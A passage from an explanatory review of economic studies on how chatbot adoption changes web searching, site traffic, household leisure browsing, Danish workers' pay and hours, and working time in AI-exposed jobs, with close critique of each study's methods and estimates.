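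Callaway and Sant'Anna's method handles this correctly, since ATT(g, t) can take any value for each starting date and each period. But it can't explain the values it produces. Suppose researchers estimate these effects on weekly searches:

| Started in | Effect in 2024 | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| 2025 | | −4 | −8 |
| 2026 | | | −4 |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. The first is that the chatbot never improved, but people gradually learned to use it and replaced four more searches each year. The second is that people never got better at using the chatbot, but it improved enough to replace four more searches per person each year. In that case, each year's new adopters must have had four fewer searches to replace than the previous year's, which is plausible if the people with the most to gain started first.

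More data of the same kind can't decide between the two explanations, because time since adoption always equals the current date minus the starting date. Any steady trend in learning would therefore produce the same data as a trend in model quality combined with a trend in who adopts. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If model progress stopped at the end of 2026, the effect on the 2024 group in 2027 would be −16 if people are still learning, and −12 if the earlier growth came from better models.

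Sudden changes are easier to attribute than steady ones. If searches drop in the week a new model comes out, both among people who started using AI in 2023 and among people who started last month, learning is an unlikely cause because the two groups are at very different stages of learning to use it. Researchers can also compare people who started in different years but had similar browsing habits beforehand. This reduces the differences between earlier and later adopters, but only in habits recorded in the data.

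Even without separating any of this, studies of adopters can still answer the narrower question of how much starting to use AI in 2024 had changed people's behaviour by 2026, given the models they had along the way. ATT(2024, 2026) measures this effect if parallel trends hold and some comparable people still weren't using AI in 2026. It is not a forecast for someone who first uses a chatbot in 2027.

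## What panels of adopters have found

Three groups of researchers have followed chatbot adopters in the same American clickstream panel, run by the measurement company Comscore, and their findings seem to contradict each other. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) find that adopters end up making about a fifth fewer web searches. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) find a brief rise in searches and a lasting rise in the number of websites people visit. In the November 2026 version of *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu find that searches rise in the first month and later fall by about 39%.

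All three groups date adoption to the first of three consecutive weeks with at least one chatbot visit on the desktop computer that Comscore monitors. They also compare adopters with people who adopt later, but their other choices differ.

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi, Gu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| Dates of adoption | December 2022 to December 2023 | August 2023 to January 2024 | October 2024 to July 2025 |
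| Chatbots that count towards the three weeks | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard | Several major ones | ChatGPT only |
| Comparison group | Later adopters | Later adopters and, in effect, earlier ones | Later adopters |
| Outcomes | Searches; page requests, by size of site | Visits to search engines; number of different sites | Searches |
| Longest follow-up | 47 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Searches at first | +18.4 a week (weeks 0–2) | Short-lived rise | +8.8 a week (weeks 0–3) |
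| Searches later | −7.1 a week, or 22% (weeks 20–47) | Not measured | −13.8 a week, or 39% (weeks 20–30) |

Gholami and colleagues use a two-way fixed effects regression, so people who have already adopted also serve as comparisons. The other two research teams use Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, which avoids this. The estimator probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Padilla and colleagues got broadly similar results when they repeated their analysis with two-way fixed effects.

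### Why searches rise at first

Padilla and colleagues' adopters made about 33 searches a week before adoption and 18 more a week in the first three weeks after it. A chatbot could cause some of this rise, since an answer can prompt new questions. But Padilla and colleagues attribute the spike to their adoption rule, which picks out three weeks in which the person was active at the computer and so would produce a rise even if chatbots had no effect. In the same three weeks, adopters' visits to email, shopping and news sites also rose, by 148 page requests a week from an average of 649. That estimate is only marginally significant, but a chatbot is unlikely to make people check their email more.

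Changing needs could also explain the rise, as Shi, Gu and Zhu note, if people with more to find out use both tools more. Gholami and colleagues found evidence of this in separate data from a browser extension, which recorded the browsing of 308 paid volunteers in 2025. Chatbot users visited about 21 sites in sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, 17 when they used only a search engine, and about six when they used only a chatbot. People probably use both tools when a task is complicated.

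Weekly totals show the same pattern. Among Gholami and colleagues' Comscore adopters, a week with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more visits to search engines than a week with none. They call this result descriptive and not causal, because people use chatbots more in weeks when they have more to find out.

### Fewer searches after five months

Gholami and colleagues stop following people after 12 weeks. Padilla and colleagues' adopters were also searching about as much as before at that stage, with an average change of −0.3 searches a week between weeks 3 and 19. The drop of 7.1 searches a week appeared only from about week 20. The two studies don't conflict about searching, because one ends before the other finds a decline. Gholami and colleagues' data run to the end of 2024, so they could test whether searching falls later by following the same adopters for the rest of that year.

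Both estimates of the later decline are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to −0.2 searches a week for Padilla and colleagues and from about −23 to −5 for Shi, Gu and Zhu. The second estimate is nearly twice the first, but the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. Chatbots may have displaced more searching in 2025 than in 2023, but these figures don't establish that.

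Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as people gradually learning which questions a chatbot answers well. They also argue that it makes other explanations unlikely, because any other cause would have had to coincide with adoption, do nothing for five months and then produce a large drop in searches. This is a good argument against short bursts of need, such as planning a trip, as the cause. When they moved the baseline up to five weeks before adoption, most estimates stayed within the original margin of error.

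The argument is weaker against needs that last for months. Suppose someone adopts a chatbot at the start of a four-month project that adds seven searches a week, and the chatbot replaces seven. Their searching doesn't change until the project ends, when it falls by seven a week. The later estimate of −7 would be correct, but the chatbot would have replaced just as many searches in the first month, so the change in the estimate wouldn't reflect learning.

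The school year could also produce a delayed drop. A student who adopts in mid-January reaches week 20 in early June, when term is over. If students are more common among winter adopters than among later adopters, part of the students' summer lull would look like an effect of AI. This is a bigger worry for Shi, Gu and Zhu, whose estimates for weeks 20 to 30 all fall between mid-March and early July 2025. Padilla and colleagues' later estimates run into autumn 2023, when students were back at school.

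The comparison group also shrinks towards the end of each panel. In the last week that Shi, Gu and Zhu can estimate, only the 45 households that adopted last remain as comparisons.

Padilla and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They gave every adopter a random adoption date, re-estimated the effect, and repeated this 100 times. The false effects centred on zero, so a general trend in the panel did not create the result. But random dates don't coincide with anyone's new job or dissertation, so the false effects would centre on zero even if changing needs explained the whole drop. Shi, Gu and Zhu accept this limit for their own comparison of adopters, which they say describes changes that accompany adoption and does not establish that ChatGPT caused them.

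The average also combines groups of adopters with very different estimates, although Padilla and colleagues conclude that the groups don't differ meaningfully. In weeks 20 to 47, people who adopted around April 2023, when Microsoft removed the waiting list for its Bing Chat, made an estimated 18.8 fewer searches a week, while people who adopted in the six weeks before them made 0.1 more. The gap is about twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

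The April group's Google searches didn't fall, so its entire decline was on other search engines, mainly Bing and Yahoo. Some of these people may have moved from Bing's results page to the chat feature on the same site. That would be displacement, but it would depend on one company's decision to put the two tools side by side.

### Which searches and which sites

The 2022–23 data include most of the text of people's web searches. Padilla and colleagues used that text to estimate the change in several kinds of search in weeks 20 to 47.

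| Kind of search | Weekly average before adoption | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (at least six words) | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| Contains a question word, such as "how" | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Short (one or two words) | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| A website's name plus other words | 1.5 | −0.4 | −27% |
| A website's name only | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% |

The last row matters most for judging the method. Chatbots in 2023 gave almost no links, so they could hardly replace a search for "reddit" by someone who wants to visit Reddit. If the method works, these searches should not fall. The estimated fall is 30%, about the same as for the other kinds, although Padilla and colleagues report no significant decline and UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* says that such searches held steady. The estimate isn't statistically significant because people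 make fewer than one such search a week, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 70% to a rise of 9%.

Searches for a website's name are a placebo, like the pencil in the regressions on computer use, but the test is inconclusive. The result is consistent with chatbots replacing searches that ask questions without affecting the placebo searches, and also with something else lowering every kind of search by about 30%.

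Padilla and colleagues treat visits to email, shopping and news sites as unaffected by chatbots and use them to control for how active people are online. The estimated change in these visits in weeks 20 to 47 is −778 page requests a week, with a standard error of 825 and an average of 649 before adoption. This estimate is too imprecise to show that chatbots don't affect these visits. If they do, controlling for the visits would bias the result. Without these controls, the estimated fall is 9.7 searches a week instead of 7.1, so the direction of the main result doesn't depend on them.

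Other estimated declines are also larger than the averages they started from. Page requests to online learning platforms, such as the language course Duolingo, fell by an estimated 124 a week from an average of 56. Among the third of adopters who visited shopping sites most, the number of ads seen fell by an estimated 561 a week from an average of 365. Neither count can go below zero, so these can't be literal declines from the earlier average. A difference-in-differences estimate can exceed that average if the comparison group's visits rose sharply, for example when students among the later adopters went back to school, or if a few very heavy users dominate the data. The direction of these effects is plausible, but their sizes are not reliable.

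Padilla and colleagues also find that small websites lost traffic. They ranked sites by traffic and divided them into four groups with equal total traffic, so the top group had seven sites and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Page requests to the bottom group fell by 42%. Visits from search engines to the least-visited sites fell by about 21%, though this result is only marginally significant. Requests to the 500 largest sites showed no detectable fall. The estimated change in total page requests was close to zero, but the margin of error is about a quarter of the total either way, so overall browsing could have grown or shrunk considerably.

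Websites probably lose visits when people move their searches to a chatbot. Shi, Gu and Zhu find that 31.1% of Google queries led to a click on an outside website, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

Gholami and colleagues' finding that people visit more sites after adoption is compatible with the losses at small sites, because people can visit more sites while opening fewer pages. Suppose a man visits 30 small sites a week and opens 20 pages on each, or 600 pages in all. After adopting a chatbot, he follows its suggestions to 36 small sites but opens only 10 pages on each, or 360 in all. He visits 20% more sites but opens 40% fewer pages. Gholami and colleagues suggest that adopters may make more one-off visits and fewer repeat visits. Blank and colleagues found that ChatGPT households spend more time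 on leisure browsing, which would also fit a wider range of sites.

The timing also differs, since the rise Gholami and colleagues found occurs in the first 12 weeks and is already shrinking by week 12, while the losses at small sites appear after week 20. Padilla and colleagues counted distinct sites only in education, where adopters visited about 0.5 fewer sites a week, from an average of 1.3. Counting distinct sites and page requests for the same people over the same year would settle the question, and the panel has the data to do this.

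### When ChatGPT began to search the web

Shi, Gu and Zhu use the release of ChatGPT Search, a feature that retrieves web pages to answer a question, to study whether a better product displaces more searching. OpenAI opened the feature to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with accounts on 16 December, and to people without accounts on 5 February 2025.

They first compared households that adopted ChatGPT before 5 February with those that adopted later, at the same number of weeks after adoption. In weeks 4 to 19, weekly searches fell by 0.5 among the 366 earlier households and by 14.8 among the 642 later ones. We would expect this if web search made the chatbot a closer substitute for Google.

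However, the comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Shi, Gu and Zhu point out. The two groups' searches were already following different trends before adoption (a test rejects parallel trends, p = 0.023). The same kind of test does not reject parallel trends for adopters as a whole (p = 0.295), so the problem affects the comparison between early and late adopters more than the 39% decline. Shi, Gu and Zhu also chose the estimator for this comparison after trying others, and they call the inference exploratory.

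Only 54 of the later households still contributed to the estimate at week 19. When Shi, Gu and Zhu used the same 54 households for every week, the difference between the groups in weeks 0 to 19 shrank from −12.8 searches to −7.5 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Much of the original difference therefore comes from households that started later in the spring or summer and dropped out of the calculation early.

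Their other design uses a change whose timing the households did not choose. It follows 945 households that were already using ChatGPT without an account when they got web search on 5 February 2025. The comparison group is 429 households that used Google's chatbot, Gemini, and had not used ChatGPT. The data cover 18 weeks before the change and 25 weeks after it.

ChatGPT sessions rose by 0.12 a week relative to the Gemini households, but web searches changed by 0.00, with a margin of error of about 3.7 a week. When Shi, Gu and Zhu split the households by how much they had searched before, the lighter half made 3.7 fewer searches a week (about 36%). The heavier half made 2.9 more, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the halves is statistically significant (p = 0.038).

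They suggest that the two halves search for different things. Before the change, more of the lighter searchers' clicks went to online tools and brands' own sites, and fewer went to social media. A chatbot can replace a maths tool but not a discussion on Reddit. The direct evidence for this is weak. Clicks from search engines to online tools fell by 46% under their main method, but by only 10% under an alternative method, which isn't statistically significant.

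The size of the fall among lighter searchers is also hard to explain. Their ChatGPT sessions rose by only 0.11 a week, or about one extra session every nine weeks. If the extra sessions had replaced the searches, each would have replaced about 34. Web search may instead have made their existing sessions more useful. The count of sessions may also be too low, because it relies on records of a conversation loading, and use without an account rarely creates them. Of the 9,481 households in the panel that visited ChatGPT, only 348 ever produced such a record without logging in. Comscore's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

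Shi, Gu and Zhu also chose this estimator, and the split by earlier searching, after comparing alternatives. A test for different trends across all 18 earlier weeks detects none (p = 0.248), but one limited to weeks 9 to 2 before the change comes closer to detecting a difference (p = 0.068). The alternative method gives a smaller fall of 2.8 searches among lighter searchers. These results are reasonable evidence that some people searched less, but not a reliable measure of how much less.

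The 39% fall among adopters and the overall result of zero are compatible because they measure different net effects. The 39% is the change within households after they started using ChatGPT. The zero is the change among households that already used a chatbot, after that chatbot gained one feature. Those households may have moved the searches that a chatbot could easily replace to the chatbot long before February 2025.

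### Different people or a better product

The three studies cover different people as well as periods with different chatbots. Adopters in 2022–23 searched far more than other people. Padilla and colleagues' 2,041 adopters made 33 searches a week, compared with an average of 8 across the panel's 74,940 regularly active members. The gap is wider under a stricter adoption rule.

| Consecutive weeks of use required | Adopters | Searches a week before adoption |
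|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,056 | 27 |
| 3 | 2,041 | 33 |
| 4 | 1,309 | 37 |
| 5 | 922 | 44 |

The 2,041 adopters were heavy searchers but made only about 11% of the active panel's searches, so their 22% drop lowered the panel's total by about 2.4%. That would be a small change for Google. A company's total search volume could easily keep growing while people who use chatbots search much less.

The larger fall in 2024–25 could therefore be due to a better chatbot, adopters with more replaceable searches, the exclusion of people who used only Bing Chat or Bard, or chance. Shi, Gu and Zhu also weighted their households to match the American population by age and income. Researchers could remove the differences in method by applying one rule and one set of outcomes to every year of the panel, but they would still not know how much of any remaining difference came from the chatbot and how much from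 the adopters.

None of the three studies covers phones, so any searches that adopters moved from a laptop to a phone would count as displaced.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of Danish workers to government records to see whether people work less or earn more, which browsing panels can't show. The surveys covered 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including teachers, accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about their use of chatbots. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, matched each worker's answers to their monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

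They then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effects on earnings, hourly wages and recorded hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large productivity gains, and in each of the 11 occupations.

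Workers who use chatbots may still differ from those who don't in ways that change over time, so Humlum and Vestergaard also compared employers. Some encouraged staff to use chatbots, and some also bought company versions and ran training. Others did none of these things, though many were otherwise similar. In those workplaces, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, the shares were 93% and 28%.

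An employer's policy on chatbots applies to everyone, so it depends less on any one worker's circumstances, such as a sudden rise in workload. If chatbots changed hiring or pay, workplaces that encouraged them should have started to differ from the others after 2022. No such difference appeared in employment, total wages, job creation, job losses, or the mix of people who joined and left.

Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI in the United States, and Humlum and Vestergaard find the same pattern in Denmark. But employment fell just as much in workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, so the firms that adopted them did not drive the decline. The decline could have another cause, or employers in general could be hiring fewer young people because of what they expect AI to do.

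Employers do not encourage chatbot use at random, however. A firm may start a programme because it is growing or because it is in trouble, and either would affect pay and hiring anyway. Encouragement also does more than raise use. Among chatbot users, 17% in workplaces with an initiative reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks. Comparing workplaces therefore measures the effect of a whole programme, and comparing users with non-users misses any change that affects both groups.

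The 2% limit for a whole workplace is also consistent with an effect of several per cent on the workers who started using chatbots because of their employer's policy. Humlum and Vestergaard say that employers' initiatives nearly doubled the share of workers using chatbots, from about 40%, so an initiative changed the behaviour of roughly 40 workers in 100. If the average effect on all workers in such a workplace were 2%, the effect on those 40 would be 5%.

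### What recorded hours leave out

The normal full-time week in Denmark is 37 hours, so a 2% change is about 44 minutes. American workers in the Census Bureau's survey typically reported saving one to two hours a week with AI. If Danish chatbot users saved as much and their recorded hours fell by the same amount, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected the drop. So either the savings are smaller than people say, or they do not shorten the recorded week.

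In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks in their job. An office clerk might spend three hours a day drafting letters before getting a chatbot, and afterwards spend one hour drafting, one hour checking drafts and one hour helping customers. The register would record the same hours before and after this change, even if she spent the third hour reading the news instead.

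Chatbots may shorten some work that was never in the records. A teacher who used to plan lessons at home until nine in the evening may now finish at eight, which gives her five more hours of free time a week. If the register contains only the hours her employer pays for, as is likely for salaried staff, it shows no change. The register can also omit extra work, such as evenings spent learning to use the new tools.

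Humlum and Vestergaard do find a difference in changes of occupation, which are visible in the records. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more in newly entered occupations than non-users, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. Many had moved into IT support and office work, which do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average for all users.

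Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to skills they would otherwise lack, and so help them move into better-paid work. But the job change could also lead to the chatbot use. The survey asked about chatbot use in late 2024, and someone who moved into IT support in 2023 may have started using a chatbot because the new job called for it. That person would still appear in the data as an adopter who moved into better-paid work. Comparing the dates of the first chatbot use and the job change would help, but people often prepare for a new job before they start it, and might use a chatbot to apply.

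## Using earlier habits to predict who adopts

People in the adopter panels chose when to start using a chatbot, and many may have started because something else in their lives was changing. *Exposure designs* try to avoid this problem by predicting who adopts from people's habits before ChatGPT came out. Someone who spent much of 2021 reading Wikipedia had more use for a chatbot than someone who spent the same hours on Facebook, and a job loss in 2024 can't have changed what either of them did in 2021. Researchers compare people whose earlier habits made them more or less likely to adopt, whether or not they did, and estimate the effect of AI from the difference.

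### Scoring websites and households

Blank and colleagues built an exposure score for American households from Comscore's browsing panel, the same panel the three adopter studies used. They had an AI model list five main things people do on each of the 160,000 most visited websites, then judge how many of the five ChatGPT could at least partly take over. Facebook scored 0 out of 5, YouTube 1, Amazon 2, Google 3, Reddit 4 and Wikipedia 5. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time that went to sites scoring 4 or 5. Average exposure was about 11%.

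A household that did nothing online but search Google would therefore have an exposure of zero, although chatbots clearly compete with search engines. Blank and colleagues set the cut-off there because they expected people to switch only if ChatGPT covered most of what they did on a site. The score is an AI model's estimate of how useful ChatGPT might be, so it needs checking against actual use. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had tried ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 12% of the least exposed third.

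### The two stages

Suppose leisure browsing grew by 4 minutes a week more in the most exposed third than in the least exposed third. Adoption differed between them by 8 households in 100. If exposure changed leisure browsing only by leading people to adopt ChatGPT, dividing the browsing difference by the adoption difference, as for a random offer, gives an effect of 4 / 0.08 = 50 minutes a week per complier.

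Researchers usually run the calculation as two regressions:

Stage 1: A = πE + controls + u

Stage 2: ΔY = τÂ + controls + e

A is 1 if the household has used ChatGPT and 0 otherwise, E is the logarithm of its exposure, and Â is its predicted adoption from stage 1. ΔY is the change in the household's browsing, and the error terms u and e cover everything else. With a single instrument, the estimate of τ equals the change in browsing per unit of exposure divided by π, the change in adoption per unit of exposure.

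The method requires that exposure be unrelated to anything else that changes browsing, and that it affect browsing only through adoption, a condition economists call the *exclusion restriction*. Browsing habits, unlike a lottery, don't meet the first condition by design, so Blank and colleagues compare only households of similar income and age in the same metropolitan area. They also control for the exposure predicted by the broad types of site a household visited. This leaves differences in exposure such as those between two households that spent equally long on education sites, one on sites ChatGPT can replace and the other on sites it can't.

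If exposure puts nobody off ChatGPT, the result is a local average treatment effect (LATE). It applies to the compliers, the households that adopted because their earlier browsing was exposed. They are probably a minority of adopters, since 12% adopted even in the least exposed third.

### Four and a half times as much leisure browsing

Blank and colleagues compared each household's browsing in 2022 and 2024, for 42,886 households. They measured time in logarithms, where a change of 0.01, or one *log point*, is about 1%. A household with one more unit of log exposure, or about 2.7 times as much exposure, was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and its leisure browsing had grown by 0.029 more. Dividing 0.029 by 0.019 gives about 1.5, or 150 log points, which is roughly 4.5 times as much leisure browsing.

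| Time on home computers | Change per unit of exposure | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT (logs) | As a multiple of earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.024 | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| Leisure sites | 0.029 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| Productive sites, including ChatGPT | 0.000 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Mixed sites, such as YouTube | −0.006 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

"Productive" covers activities that resemble unpaid work, such as education, job search and shopping. The share of adopters' browsing spent on search fell by about 18 percentage points, and the share spent on games rose by 10.

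When Blank and colleagues compared adopters with similar non-adopters, adopters' leisure browsing had grown by about 48% more and their productive browsing by about 71% more. We would expect this if people take up ChatGPT when they have more to do. When they use exposure as an instrument for adoption, the extra productive browsing disappears, which is a point in the method's favour, but the leisure effect becomes nearly four times as large in logs.

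The margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times the earlier amount. Productive browsing is described as unchanged, but the data are compatible with anything between about a third of the earlier time and almost three times as much.

The estimates are also inconsistent for a typical household. Leisure sites took up less than a fifth of browsing time in 2021. If a household spends 18 of every 100 minutes on them, and that time rises to 4.5 times as much while other browsing stays the same, its total reaches about 163 minutes. That is 1.6 times the original total, but the estimate for all sites is 3.5 times. At least one of the estimates is probably too high, although compliers may instead have unusual browsing habits.

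### A small leak, multiplied by 53

Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on leisure browsing, but one more unit of exposure goes with 0.01 extra growth in it for some other reason. That is a difference of 1% over two years. The calculation divides 0.01 by 0.019 and gives about 0.5, so ChatGPT appears to raise leisure browsing by around 69%. In general,

estimate = true effect + direct effect of exposure / π

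Since π is 0.019, the division multiplies any direct effect by about 53. A direct effect of 0.029, or 3% in two years, would produce the whole result. A strong first stage doesn't prevent this, because the multiplication depends on the size of π, and exposure can predict a small change in adoption very reliably. The F-statistic, which measures how reliably the instrument predicts adoption, is 104, far above the traditional minimum of 10.

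Direct effects of this size are plausible. Several of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, such as Quizlet and MathXL. A pupil who used them daily in 2021 may have left school by 2024 and have more free time at the computer. Controlling for the types of site that households visited removes some of this effect, but not the difference between a pupil who relied on Quizlet and a retired person who took an online course.

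Blank and colleagues' main defence is that more and less exposed households followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap opened mostly in 2024, when adoption grew fastest. This makes a long-running difference between the groups less likely. But the 0.029 estimate has a standard error of about 0.014, so a test of similar precision would usually miss a drift of 0.01. The pre-release comparison would also miss later changes in a household, such as a pupil leaving school in 2023.

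The results by income suggest a problem with the estimates. Among low-income households, the estimated effect on leisure browsing is 4.5 in logs, or about 93 times the earlier amount. A household that started with 15 minutes a day would end up browsing for more than 23 hours a day. The estimates for middle- and high-income households are around a doubling, and neither is statistically significant. The average effect therefore depends heavily on the low-income estimate, which can't be right.

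### Phones and offline time

The panel doesn't include phones, so the estimate could be too high as well as incomplete. A survey that Blank and colleagues cite found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 9% to 12% of households in the panel around that time. If home computer data miss half of the adoption that exposure causes, π should be 0.038. The leisure effect would then be about 0.76 in logs, which means roughly twice as much browsing rather than 4.5 times as much.

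The missing devices also affect the interpretation. Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT frees time for leisure by speeding up productive tasks. But time on productive sites did not fall in their estimates, so the extra hours of leisure browsing must have come from activities the panel doesn't record, such as paperwork, sleep, television or phone use. If people watched videos on a laptop instead of a phone, their total leisure time would not have changed.

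Browsing around ChatGPT visits gives some support to the argument. In half-hour intervals that included ChatGPT, about 80% of browsing time went to productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. This makes it unlikely that people use ChatGPT mostly for entertainment, but it doesn't show whether their tasks took less time.

### From browsing time to efficiency

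Blank and colleagues estimate the gain in efficiency using a model in which a household divides its computer time between productive tasks and leisure, and each extra minute on either is worth less than the one before.

They first estimate how browsing changes when people have more computer time for a reason unrelated to AI, using rain, which keeps people indoors, as a second instrument. When total browsing rises by 10%, productive browsing rises by about 9.3% and leisure browsing by about 13.7%. So if adopters had merely spent more time at the computer, a 151-log-point rise in leisure browsing would have come with a rise of about 102 points in productive browsing (0.68 × 151). The actual rise was 1 point. In the model, the missing 101 log points reflect people finishing productive tasks faster, an efficiency gain of about 175%. The gain is smaller if ChatGPT also makes leisure more efficient,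 and allowing for a leisure gain of up to half as much gives the published range of 76% to 176%.

Blank and colleagues offer three reasons why the range is larger than the 25% to 56% they report from workplace experiments. People are often novices at the tasks they do at home, and novices gain most from AI. The compliers' browsing overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT can do. One question can also replace a long search. For example, someone with a leaking tap can get instructions in under two minutes instead of spending 20 to 30 minutes on forums and videos.

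These arguments for a large effect are reasonable, but the second is weaker than it looks. In the model, households adopt if the tool saves them more time than it takes to learn. Those that would save the most relative to the learning time would adopt at almost any level of exposure, so they are not compliers.

The larger problem is that 76% to 176% is not the speed-up itself. It is what Blank and colleagues call a *scaled* gain:

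scaled gain (in logs) = (1 − η) × ln(1 + δ)

Here δ is the real gain in speed, and η measures how slowly extra productive time loses its value. In the central case, η is about 0.84, so the log of the real gain is more than six times the log of the scaled gain. The published range then implies that productive tasks became between 32 and 520 times as fast. The leaking tap, an example chosen to show how large a gain can be, implies only a 10- to 15-fold gain. The comparison with workplace experiments is therefore misleading, because those experiments measured real gains. Either the estimate of leisure browsing is much too high or the model doesn't describe how households divide their time, so the range should not count as evidence of how much faster AI makes household tasks.

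### Longer working weeks in exposed jobs

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) finds less leisure among exposed people. It uses diaries from the American Time Use Survey and measures exposure by occupation, based on how much of a job's work ChatGPT could help with. Two of the three economists behind the household study helped create that measure, so the two papers use a similar concept of exposure.

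In a comparison of diaries from 2022 and 2023, working time rose by 3.75 hours a week more in a job at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. These changes are large relative to the averages of 35 hours of work and 55 of leisure. The comparison holds constant each occupation's usual hours and anything that affected a whole industry or state in a given year.

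The diaries do not record AI use, so the study cannot estimate how much more people in exposed jobs use AI (the first stage). The 3.75 hours resemble an ITT, with an exposed job in place of an offer. Blank and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work by July 2023. Even if use differed by 20 points between the two kinds of job, each user would have to work almost 19 hours a week more (3.75 / 0.2) to produce the difference. That is hard to reconcile with the Danish records, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no change in hours.

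AI could lengthen the working week of people who don't use it, for example if employers expect more from everyone. Jiang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, arguing that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and workers easier to monitor, and that competition passes the gains to employers and customers. Among jobs that people can do from home, those more exposed to AI monitoring had working weeks about 2.2 hours longer after 2020. The self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such pattern. This comparison is a sensible placebo test, but the self-employed are only a tenth of the sample, and the test concerns monitoring during the pandemic, not ChatGPT.

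They find a similar pattern from 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure by how closely a job's tasks match heavily cited AI patents. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure goes with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 when they compare each occupation only with itself over time. But the patents include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002 and Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013. Jobs that match those patents closely involve a lot of computer use, so the longer hours may have as much to do with laptops and smartphones as with AI.

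### Can both be right?

The two studies measure different parts of people's time. Suppose a woman in an exposed job works three more hours a week and spends three fewer with friends. She also watches two hours of films on her laptop instead of her television. Her diary shows three hours less leisure and no change in screen leisure, while the browsing panel shows two hours more leisure. Jiang and colleagues found that the lost leisure was mainly time away from screens, such as relaxing and socialising, and that screen leisure hardly changed.

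The studies also cover different situations. Someone who finishes an online form early at home keeps the time saved, but an employer can fill time saved on the job with more work. Whether employers do this may depend on the workplace. Suh and Oh link Korean workers' leisure on the job to output targets that are often fixed. A diary would probably count much of that leisure as work, so a longer recorded workday doesn't necessarily mean more effort.

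The timing is harder to reconcile. Blank and colleagues find little change in browsing until 2024, which they attribute to low adoption before then. Jiang and colleagues find a change of almost four hours in the working week, though their comparison ends in 2023. If few people were using ChatGPT by then, something else about exposed jobs may explain much of that change.

### What else exposure measures

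*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) tests how far exposure captures AI rather than older technology. In a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% used generative AI at work. Adoption rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly a quarter in the most exposed. Each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with 10.1 percentage points more adoption, or 4.9 points after Henseke controlled for education, computer use, industry and similar traits. Differences in workers and workplaces therefore accounted for about half of the link between exposure and adoption.

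Henseke then asked whether AI had changed workers' tasks, using a *shift-share* instrument that multiplies an occupation's exposure to AI by how common AI use is in the rest of the country's workforce. The instrument predicts the most adoption among exposed occupations in countries where many people use AI. Because the analysis also controls for average differences between countries and between broad occupations, the exclusion restriction fails only if something other than AI changes exposed jobs more in high-adoption countries than elsewhere.

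Henseke thought the most likely confounder was broader digitalisation, such as the shift to remote work, and added the share of people who work from home as a control. This reduced the first-stage F-statistic from 43.2 to 18.7. The instrument still predicted adoption, but part of its strength had come from digital working in general. Using official figures on firms' use of AI instead of workers' reports gave an F-statistic of 32.5.

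The study found no detectable effect of AI on whether workers said technology had removed or created tasks. Henseke argues that any remaining influence of digitalisation would push the estimates upwards, which makes the lack of an effect more convincing. But the estimate for new tasks ranges from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of 42 if a whole workforce took up AI, so it rules out very little.

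This reassurance doesn't apply to a household study that reports a large effect, because any upward bias would inflate that effect. Remote work is a plausible source of such bias. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, finds that remote work leads firms to adopt AI. Schubert, who also co-authored the household study, used American job advertisements to compare firms that offered different amounts of remote work in 2021 and 2022. The instrument relies on competition for staff. If two firms' jobs suit remote work equally well, the firm that hires in cities with many other such jobs faces more pressure to offer it.

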